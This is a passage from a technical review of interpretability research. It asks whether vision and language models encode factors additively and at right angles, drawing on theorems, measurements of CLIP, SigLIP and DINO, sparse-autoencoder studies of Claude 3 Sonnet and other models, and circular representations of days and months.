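$$\arg\max_j \, r^{T}_{i,j}(h_c) = c_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } c$$

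*Stability* means that readouts trained on two different permitted sets agree on the probability of each value, and not only on which is the most likely:

$$p^{T}_i(j \mid h) = p^{T'}_i(j \mid h), \qquad \text{where } \; p^{T}_i(j \mid h) = \frac{\exp r^{T}_{i,j}(h)}{\sum_m \exp r^{T}_{i,m}(h)}$$

Transferability implies divisibility, but it doesn't imply stability. The stars shifted by 0.5 have the first property and lack the second.

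The theorem covers factors with two values and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or all sets made up of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, that means 513 of the 1,024 combinations or only 11. (For the four coloured shapes, both rules allow any three.) If the three conditions hold, then

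$$h_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Each state is the sum of one component per factor, and the change from red to green is at right angles to the change from circle to star.

### From gradient descent to right angles

The proof starts from a known result about gradient descent. If some boundary separates two classes perfectly, the learned boundary approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The weights never stop growing, so the proof rescales them until the nearest examples score +1 and −1.

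Some permitted training set has the green star as its only green object. The star is then the green example nearest the boundary, so it scores +1. Every other green object is the only green one in some other permitted set, so it scores +1 there. Stability makes the colour readout identical across all these sets, so every green object scores exactly +1 and every red object exactly −1, whatever its shape.

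Let *P* be the green star and *Q* the red star, which differs only in colour. When *P* is the only green object in training, the shortest line from *P* to the red examples crosses the boundary at right angles. This line ends at *P* − **v**, where **v** = 2**w**/‖**w**‖² and **w** is the readout's weight vector. The end point could be a single red object or a weighted average of several. Similarly, when *Q* is the only red object in training, the shortest line from *Q* to the green examples ends at *Q* + **v**, which could be a weighted average of green objects.

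These two end points add up to *P* + *Q*. Both *P* and *Q* are stars and score +1 on the shape readout, so the end points' shape scores must add up to 2. A blend of objects that each score +1 or −1 can't score above +1, so each end point must score exactly +1 and contain only stars. The same argument applies to any other factors, and the only red object that *P* − **v** can contain is *Q*, so *P* − *Q* = **v**.

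Every green object differs from its red counterpart by this same **v**, which makes the code additive. Since *P* and *Q* have equal shape scores, adding **v** does not change the shape readout, so **v** is perpendicular to that readout's weights. The vector that changes shape is parallel to those weights, so it is perpendicular to **v**.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If the components add up and are at right angles, no red object is closer to a green object than the red one that differs from it only in colour. Every permitted training set contains at least one pair that differs only in colour, and likewise for each other factor. Gradient descent therefore finds the same boundary whichever permitted set it trains on, and that boundary is right for every combination. The decoders described earlier failed on new combinations even when researchers gave them the true factor values,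 but they were nonlinear networks that had to generate whole images, so their failure doesn't contradict this result.

### One dimension per factor

Divisibility alone sets a minimum number of dimensions. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination has no region. More generally, *k* flat boundaries in fewer than *k* dimensions make fewer than 2ᵏ regions, so a code for *k* two-valued factors needs at least *k* dimensions.

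Having more values per factor doesn't raise this minimum. For example, sizes from 1 to *n* can lie along one axis, and a readout can give size *j* the score 2*jx* − *j*² at position *x*. This equals *x*² − (*x* − *j*)², which is highest when *j* is the size nearest to *x*. When Uselis and colleagues optimised states directly, with no network producing them, ordinary cross-entropy came close to the minimum of *k* dimensions, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about 2*k*.

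The minimum number of dimensions is much higher if a readout must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. For *k* factors with *n* values each, the minimum is then 1 + *k*(*n* − 1), so ten factors with twenty values each need 191 dimensions instead of 10.

Superposition is consistent with these bounds. They apply when every combination of features needs its own region, but superposition works because most combinations never occur.

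### How much depends on stability

Readouts can classify new combinations correctly without right angles, as the stars shifted by 0.5 show, and without exact additivity. For example, moving only the green star from (4, 3) to (4.5, 3) breaks the parallelogram, but readouts trained on any three of the objects still classify the fourth correctly. The strict geometry follows only from requiring every permitted training set to lead to the same probabilities.

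Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealisation. They defend it by arguing that, without it, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the data, so a slight change in the training set can redraw them. Some of their examples allow perfect linear classification even though a sum of components explains as little as 32 per cent of the variance. Approximate stability presumably leads to approximate additivity, but the theorem doesn't establish how close the approximation must be.

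It's also unclear how the stability condition applies to models in use. The theorem concerns readouts that are retrained many times on top of a fixed encoder, but developers train an encoder once, on one dataset. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, often uses a single set of readouts, which its text encoder produces from prompts such as "a photo of a cat". Nobody retrains these on different combinations, so instability across training sets would never be observed.

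Although the theorem assumes a linear readout, it can also cover networks with nonlinear layers before the final readout, because those layers can count as part of the encoder. But it then constrains only the last layer before the readout, and earlier layers could use a joint code. Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes fail on new combinations when features are in superposition, even if the state is an exact sum of feature directions. A network with such a code would need a nonlinear step to read it, as with the shared unit for cats and pianos.

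Finally, the proof covers only factors with two values. For factors with more values, the only evidence comes from states optimised directly. A sum of components explained at least 70 per cent of the variance in most of those runs, and components for different factors came closer to right angles as the number of factors grew.

### Measuring CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close pretrained vision models come to this geometry. They tested several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images and captions, and of DINO, which learns from images alone. The images came from three collections that vary known factors in a regular grid: dSprites (simple coloured shapes, six factors), MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm, seven factors) and PUG-Animal (computer-rendered animals, four factors).

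They recovered the components by averaging, a method taken from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to captions. The component for red is the average state of all red objects minus the average state of all objects. In a complete grid, every shape is equally common among the red objects, so the shapes cancel out. For the rectangle of coloured shapes, the overall average is (2.5, 2), the red component is (−1.5, 0) and the star component is (0, 1). These add up to (1, 3), the position of the red star.

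Averaging produces components for any code, factorised or not, so the test is how well the components' sums reproduce the actual states. R² measures this as the share of the variance that the sums explain. Before calculating it, Uselis and colleagues discarded every direction that linear readouts for the factors didn't use. They also *whitened* the remaining directions, rescaling them to have equal variance so that no single factor could dominate the score.

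A perfectly additive code would score 1. The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and an untrained network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42.

The researchers tested whether components were at right angles by measuring the absolute cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. The cosine between components of different factors, such as a colour and a shape, averaged 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained models and 0.32 in the untrained network. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. Random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these models, would be even closer, with an average of about 0.03.

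Pairs of components from the same factor averaged 0.53 to 0.55. The theorem doesn't predict these averages, which are high partly because the values of an ordered factor such as size lie almost along a line. Most ordered factors needed only one or two dimensions to cover 95 per cent of the variation between their values. On ImageNet-AO, a collection of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, the difference between same-factor and different-factor pairs nearly disappeared. In one version of CLIP, pairs of nouns averaged 0.10, pairs of adjectives 0.14, and adjectives paired with nouns 0.07.

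The result most relevant to the theorem is that models with more additive codes recognised more of the factors in unseen combinations. The researchers trained readouts on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. The pattern appeared on all three collections, and the untrained network always came last in both additivity and recognition. It held whether the readouts were trained on 0.1 per cent of the combinations or 99.9 per cent, although it flattened where most models were nearly perfect. This is still a correlation. A model that represents shape and colour more clearly might do better on both measures, and both depend on the same trained readouts.

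### What a score of one half means

A score between 0.4 and 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. For example, Uselis and colleagues illustrate whitening with a two-dimensional code that carries no information about the second of two factors, yet scores 0.99 before whitening and 0.56 afterwards.

Discarding the directions that the readouts don't use can also make a joint code look factorised. In the 16-unit code for coloured shapes, which has one unit per colour-shape pair, the states vary in fifteen dimensions. Sums of colour and shape components account for six of these, so the R² is 0.4. But linear readouts for colour and shape trained on all sixteen pairs use exactly those six dimensions, so discarding the other nine raises the R² to 1.

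This problem is much smaller when the readouts are trained on only a few combinations. If they were trained on a tenth of a large grid, a code with one unit per combination would score only about 0.1, because the readouts would not use the units for the other combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that the scores of real models jumped only when the readouts were trained on nearly every combination. The pretrained models are therefore unlikely to use a purely joint code for these factors.

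Uselis and colleagues found the other half of the variance spread over many directions, with none dominant. This spread is compatible with joint coding as well as with noise, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the variance has no particular structure. In the 16-unit code, for example, the part that sums can't explain is spread equally over nine dimensions, and it consists entirely of information about which colour occurs with which shape.

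The researchers may also have tested the wrong list of factors. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) shows that decomposing CLIP's states with a fixed vocabulary of concepts can leave reconstruction errors if the vocabulary doesn't match the concepts the model uses. Components may also combine along curves. CLIP normally rescales its states to length 1, which places them on a sphere. A sphere can contain all the corners of a box but no three points on a straight line, so the states for three or more sizes can't lie along one. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on a method that combines directions for objects and attributes along a curved surface instead of in flat space. Such a representation could keep its factors separate and still score lower on a test of whether components add linearly.

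### Tests on other models and data

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), which reversed the usual test and predicted a network's activations from the factors. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a network of 1,024 units with random weights, but the quantities explained only about a fifth of the variance in its activations. They explained 99 per cent after training with a strong penalty on large weights, and 78 per cent after training without the penalty.

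Kutluozen and colleagues then drew scenes with four people and two animals and tested DINOv3, a recent version of DINO. Linear probes recovered the twelve position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 2 per cent in an untrained network. There is a limit to how much of the variance twelve directions can explain, even in a perfect code. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions reached about a third of that limit.

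This is consistent with the additive scores, because Uselis and colleagues discarded the unrelated variance before computing them. It is also consistent with factorisation, since any twelve features would account for little of the variance in a network with a thousand separate ones. But it rules out the idea that the factors researchers test are the main dimensions along which these models organise images. On dSprites and MPI3D, the factors even explained less of the variance in the pretrained models than in untrained ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the untrained networks' activations varied in only a few directions, which makes it easier for the factors to explain a large share of the variance.

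Probes trained on one drawing style partly worked on the other. When they were tested on the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. At least some of DINOv3's directions for position therefore don't depend on how the scene is drawn.

Representations of scenes with two objects also have additive structure. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that sums of components for individual properties explained up to 84 per cent of the variance in CLIP's states for captions and 71 per cent for images. The figures for untrained networks were 56 and 34 per cent. Such sums can't record which colour goes with which shape, so they can't fully represent a scene with several objects.

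*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared language models' states for "red ball" with the sum of their states for "red" and "ball". In models from Google and Mistral, the sum was almost as similar to the state for "red ball" as the state for "red-colored ball" was. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) found that sums of components predicted new combinations of attributes for words, sentences and knowledge graph entries, with some consistent failures. However, high similarity is weak evidence, because an untrained model also had high similarity scores in that study. Trager and colleagues found that the best components are averages over many phrases and differ from the states for single words. One reason is that context changes what a word contributes, as "house" does to "green" in "a green house".

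Uselis and colleagues suggest that models may move towards the additive, perpendicular geometry as they grow. So far, size alone doesn't seem to produce it. From the smallest to the largest version of DINOv3 that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, the probes' R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of variance that the positions explained fell from 26 to 17 per cent. In controlled experiments for *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that more data did not by itself produce additive codes, but a greater variety of combinations did. Once a code was additive, seeing each value in only two combinations was enough to generalise to the rest.

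## What sparse autoencoders show about language models

The tests on vision models depended on grids of images whose factors the researchers had chosen. Nobody has such a grid for everything a language model might represent, so researchers need a method that also finds candidate features. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions from the model's activations alone.

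### One activation rebuilt from two directions

An SAE's encoder estimates how strongly each dictionary direction is present in an activation **h**. Its decoder then adds the directions together in those proportions:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *dᵢ* is a direction of length 1, *eᵢ* and *cᵢ* are the encoder's weights and bias for that direction, and *b* is a constant offset. Training minimises

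$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many directions at once. Researchers usually call the dictionary's directions "features", but "entries" is a safer word because "features" implies that the network itself uses them.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activation for a red circle is (3, 4). The dictionary has entries for red, green and circle. Each entry's encoder weights equal its direction, every encoder bias is −0.1, and *b* is zero.

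| Entry | Direction | Encoder's total | Strength after the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Green | (−1, 0) | −3 − 0.1 | 0 |
| Circle | (0, 1) | 4 − 0.1 | 3.9 |

The decoder returns 2.9 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1) = (2.9, 3.9). The squared error is 0.02. If *λ* is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 6.8 = 1.36, and the loss is 1.38. Rebuilding the activation exactly would give a slightly higher loss, 1.40, so SAEs with this penalty tend to underestimate strengths. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

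An added entry for red circles, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of 4.9, and the loss falls to 0.99. Training therefore favours this entry, provided the dictionary has room for it and the encoder can keep "red" and "circle" switched off for red circles. But the activation is still the same sum of a red component and a circle component. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can hold each colour and each shape, with two entries active for each object, while a dictionary of nine can hold every pair, so that each object needs only one.

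An SAE can also make a code look factorised when it isn't. For example, an SAE with sixteen entries could perfectly rebuild the 16-unit code for coloured shapes, which has no shared component for red. Its decoder can only produce sums, whatever the network's code is like, so neither good reconstruction nor joint entries in the dictionary are evidence about whether the code is factorised.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

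The AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024 and posted it as a preprint in 2026. Its researchers trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of entries were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

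Some of the entries are abstract. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in English prose. Few entries match a single neuron. For 82 per cent of those checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

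The researchers also *clamped* entries, holding each at a chosen strength while the model ran. When they clamped the code-error entry to three times its observed maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. At minus five times that maximum, it ignored a real bug and predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

An experiment with an entry for addition is more informative about factorisation. The researchers asked Claude for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and clamped the addition entry to five times its maximum. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments, but it still correctly gave the arguments as 1 and 2. So the intervention changed the operation but not the numbers. If the model had a separate, unrelated state for every calculation, we would have no reason to expect a direction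 learned from other additions to work on this one.

They also *ablated* entries, setting them to zero, while the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five entries with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the model instead had to name the team's biggest rival, the entries for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. The Lakers entry was among the five with the largest effect on the Sacramento answer even though it was only the 70th most active across the prompt.

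### Splitting, composition and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad entry with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Splitting may only add detail, but it can also create a separate entry for each combination of factors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a dictionary with one entry for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Letter and case are separate factors, so a factorised dictionary would have one entry for the letter and one for capitals in general.

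Leask and colleagues tested whether such entries have common parts. They trained a second SAE to rebuild the directions of the 49,152 entries in a dictionary for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The second SAE had a dictionary of only 2,304 directions and used about four of them per entry, which explained 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions including science, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital E. Another language model, given only descriptions of an entry's parts, picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time.

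This supports the view that the network is factorised, because it suggests that entries that seemed indivisible are built from shared components. The support is limited because the second SAE, like the first, assumes sparse additive parts, and it left 45 per cent of the variance unexplained.

*Absorption* is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated it on artificial data with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one entry for each. When the researchers changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only with feature 0, the SAE learned one entry for "feature 0 without feature 1" and another whose direction was the sum of the two features' directions. The dictionary was no longer factorised, even though the underlying code still represented each feature in its own direction, at right angles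 to the others.

They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 counts both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect detector scores 1). It was inactive on the word "short", but an entry specific to that word was active. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but the entry was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the usual entry did for other words. Ablating the "short" entry had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction.

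So the model seems to give "short" the same S component as other words, and the SAE merged that component into a joint entry. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Because of absorption, someone who relied on an entry to detect deception, for example, could miss the cases that have their own entries.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

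If an SAE recovered the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Leask and colleagues compared SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 entries. In the larger one, 657 entries had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had missed some information, not just represented it more coarsely. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

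Dictionaries of the same size differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared just 30 per cent of their entries.

Other studies report very different rates, partly because they define a match differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted two entries as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a limit of about 26 degrees and reports an overlap of 20 per cent after training on 200 million activations. The overlap grew with more training, so some of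 the disagreement between dictionaries may be due only to stopping training early.

Entries varied widely around the average of 75 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. Removing some of the stable entries damaged the reconstructions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable entries because these are active less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable entries mentioned fragments of words 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the stable ones.

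Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but the subspace they spanned did. This would be expected if the network had a stable multidimensional component and each SAE used different axes within it, the same ambiguity that affects Gaussian factors. However, the unstable entries spread over the equivalent of about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions. A subspace that large could contain many separate components or one thoroughly mixed one, and its reappearance doesn't show which.

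### Tests that near-random directions pass

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They began with artificial activations in which 3,200 known features shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. These data really were sums of sparse features, so an SAE can reconstruct well and find the wrong parts even when its assumptions hold. (The test was a hard one. The formula for sparse optimisation gives a width of about 100, times an unspecified constant, so the features were packed close to the theoretical limit.)

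They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B whose directions could never move more than about 37 degrees from their random starting points.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Near-random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in predicting from a description when an entry is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from selected entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
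| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most relevant to factorisation. The experimenters take the model's state for "Paris", replace the strengths of selected entries with those for "Tokyo", and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its people speak. The score averages success on the two requirements.

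"Near-random" slightly overstates the case. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random directions completely, the explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so learning the directions does help. But high scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. They present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

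In the editing test, a trained selector chooses which of the 73,728 entries to swap. With that many available, it can probably assemble a suitable subspace from directions that are individually meaningless. If so, success on the test is evidence that the model keeps a city's country somewhat separate from its language, but not that either attribute corresponds to a single entry.

### The unexplained part and the strong hypothesis

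When an SAE explains 65 per cent of the variance, the rest isn't just noise. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited in Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), found that substantial parts of the error were predictable from the original activation. Some of the remainder may belong to features that are too rare for the dictionary, and some to multidimensional features or joint codes. The size of the error doesn't distinguish between these sources.

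Anthropic's researchers suspected that their dictionaries were missing many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. The model could name every London borough, but they found entries for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. They estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working entries. They also noted that a model might represent a place by combining broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. In that case, the lack of a New York City entry would be a sign of a factorised code, and a dictionary large enough to include one would add a joint entry that the model doesn't need.

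Whether something is missing depends on whether one accepts the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are directions) or only the weak one (some are). Lewis Smith drew this distinction in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thought the weak version was well supported, but later explained that he meant only that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of it. The experiments with the code-error and addition entries are such examples.

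If the strong version were true, we could infer that a model that knows the boroughs has a direction for each one. Smith objects that a system can know something without representing it internally, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program might always move knights correctly because of how its many circuits work together, without any component representing the rule. Similarly, the program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, and it need not represent the reason anywhere.

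Smith also points out that much SAE research assumes each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand on its own. A program's loop counter has a clear function, but someone who saw only the inputs on which it was high would struggle to work out what it was. The strong hypothesis could therefore be true even if many entries were uninterpretable. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

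A network's code can satisfy either version without being factorised. The 16-unit code, for example, satisfies even the strong version, and each of its directions has a meaning anyone could understand.

### How far side effects have been measured

Clamping an entry can change a behaviour in the expected way but also disturb much else, or it can fail to change the behaviour at all. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes entries that track a concept in the input from entries that promote it in the output. The former often look relevant but steer the model poorly, while the latter steer it much better. An entry that reliably detects a concept may therefore have little to do with how the model later uses that concept.

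Duan measured side effects more systematically, for 300 entries in each of four language models. For each entry, he added its direction to the activation at a strength of 1 and recorded the intervention's *stability* and *collateral spread* across a range of texts. Stability is how consistently the intervention pushed the model's predictions in the same direction. Collateral spread is the number of entries in a later layer that changed by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the model's predictions.

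Stability and collateral spread were both partly predictable before any intervention. In GPT-2, the best predictor was how crowded an entry's direction was by neighbouring directions, which fits the idea that interference causes side effects. The best predictors differed in the other models. Choosing entries predicted to do well improved both measures in GPT-2, but clearly improved only stability in Pythia-70M and only collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial.

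Stability bears more directly on factorisation, since a separate component for red should have much the same effect whatever the shape. Collateral spread is harder to interpret because some of it is correct behaviour. If a researcher switches on "California", the model should also activate "Sacramento" in a task that requires the state's capital, but Duan's measure counts this like any other change. He also monitored only a fixed set of frequently active entries, so he would have missed any effects on rarely active ones.

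Studies of behaviour also find side effects. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes steering a model that writes reports on medical images. About 35 per cent of attempts changed nothing noticeable, and 27 per cent changed both the intended content and something else. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and for some entries more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways while the intended content hardly changed. This is partly because an original report might say only that nothing significant had changed, so any more detailed report counted as a large unintended change. Duan also cites O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who improved a model's safety behaviour by SAE steering but made it worse at unrelated tasks.

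Mueller and colleagues found similar side effects even though the effects of different entries were additive. An entry can therefore act independently of the others and still carry several properties. The entries would then be separable, but they wouldn't match the factors the researchers had in mind.

### Grading the evidence for independence

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from saying that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. By that standard, SAE results support some of the three senses of independence much more strongly than others.

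Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide almost no evidence that features are statistically independent. The sparsity penalty favours having few entries active at once, and correlated entries can satisfy it as easily as independent ones. Some correlations are unavoidable, since every occurrence of "short" begins with S. Correlation doesn't count against a factorised code, however. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, the features were always at right angles, and correlation alone was enough to make the SAE merge them.

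Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give moderate evidence that subspaces are geometrically independent, and weak evidence that single directions are. In an SAE dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie closer to the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge than the entries for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite do. The San Francisco entries would overlap like this if the landmarks shared a component, but also if the SAE had cut one joint region into pieces. Better evidence is that the same subspaces reappear when SAEs are trained with different seeds, and that edits made with very different dictionaries can change the country a model gives for a city while mostly preserving the language. Neither finding shows that the subspaces are at right angles.

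Causal independence has good support in a few selected cases. The addition experiment changed one property of a calculation while preserving another, as independence would predict, but it is a single example with an extreme intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, partly because other components may compensate for the change. They also regard SAE features as underdetermined, since other decompositions of the same activity are possible. A more demanding experiment would clamp the "addition" feature across many pairs of numbers, programming languages and phrasings, and compare the results with those for entries from a near-random dictionary. If clamping the feature always changed the operation but never the numbers, and clamping the near-random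 entries did not do the same, the result would be hard to explain without a separate component for addition.

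## Features that need more than one dimension

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, but some factors need more than one. The days of the week, for example, run in a cycle. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. Several language models instead represent the days around a circle.

### The week as a circle

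Suppose a network represents each day by a point on a circle of radius 1, with neighbouring days a seventh of a turn apart.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
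| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither coordinate means anything on its own, because only the angle, which depends on both, follows the order of the days in the week. The first coordinate is the same for Thursday and Friday, and the days in each of two other pairs also share a value. The second coordinate differs for every day, but it puts them in the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

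Adding *b* days turns the point (*x*, *y*) through an angle *β* of *b* sevenths of a full turn:

$$x' = x\cos\beta - y\sin\beta, \qquad y' = x\sin\beta + y\cos\beta$$

Each new coordinate depends on both old ones. For Friday plus three days, *β* is 154 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The formula gives (1, 0), which is Monday, without a separate step for passing the end of the week.

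### When a feature is irreducible

Any point in a plane has two coordinates, so we need a reason to call the circle one feature and not two. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into either statistically independent parts or a mixture of parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example of independent parts. Dog breeds with one axis each are a mixture, because a dog has only one breed.

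The circle of days doesn't split into independent parts. If the first coordinate is −0.90, the day is Thursday or Friday, so the second must be 0.43 or −0.43. If all days are equally common, identifying a day takes 2.81 bits of information, and the two coordinates share at least 1.95 of those bits however the axes are rotated.

By the strict definition, the seven days form a mixture, because a straight line passes through any two of the seven points, so two of the days fit in one dimension. Only a continuous circle would pass the mixture test. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the strict conditions with two scores. The first is the least information the coordinates share at any rotation, and the second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

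Both scores depend only on how often different values occur. So if large objects come only in dark colours, size and brightness can count as one irreducible feature, even if the network could change and use them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and don't involve interventions.

### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE entries with similar directions, because they expected an SAE to cover a circle with many overlapping entries. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. In each of these groups, the days, months or years formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

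They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

The researchers tested whether the larger models use the circle by moving the starting day's state to another day's point on it. They set the rest of that state to its average over all the questions, so only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle.

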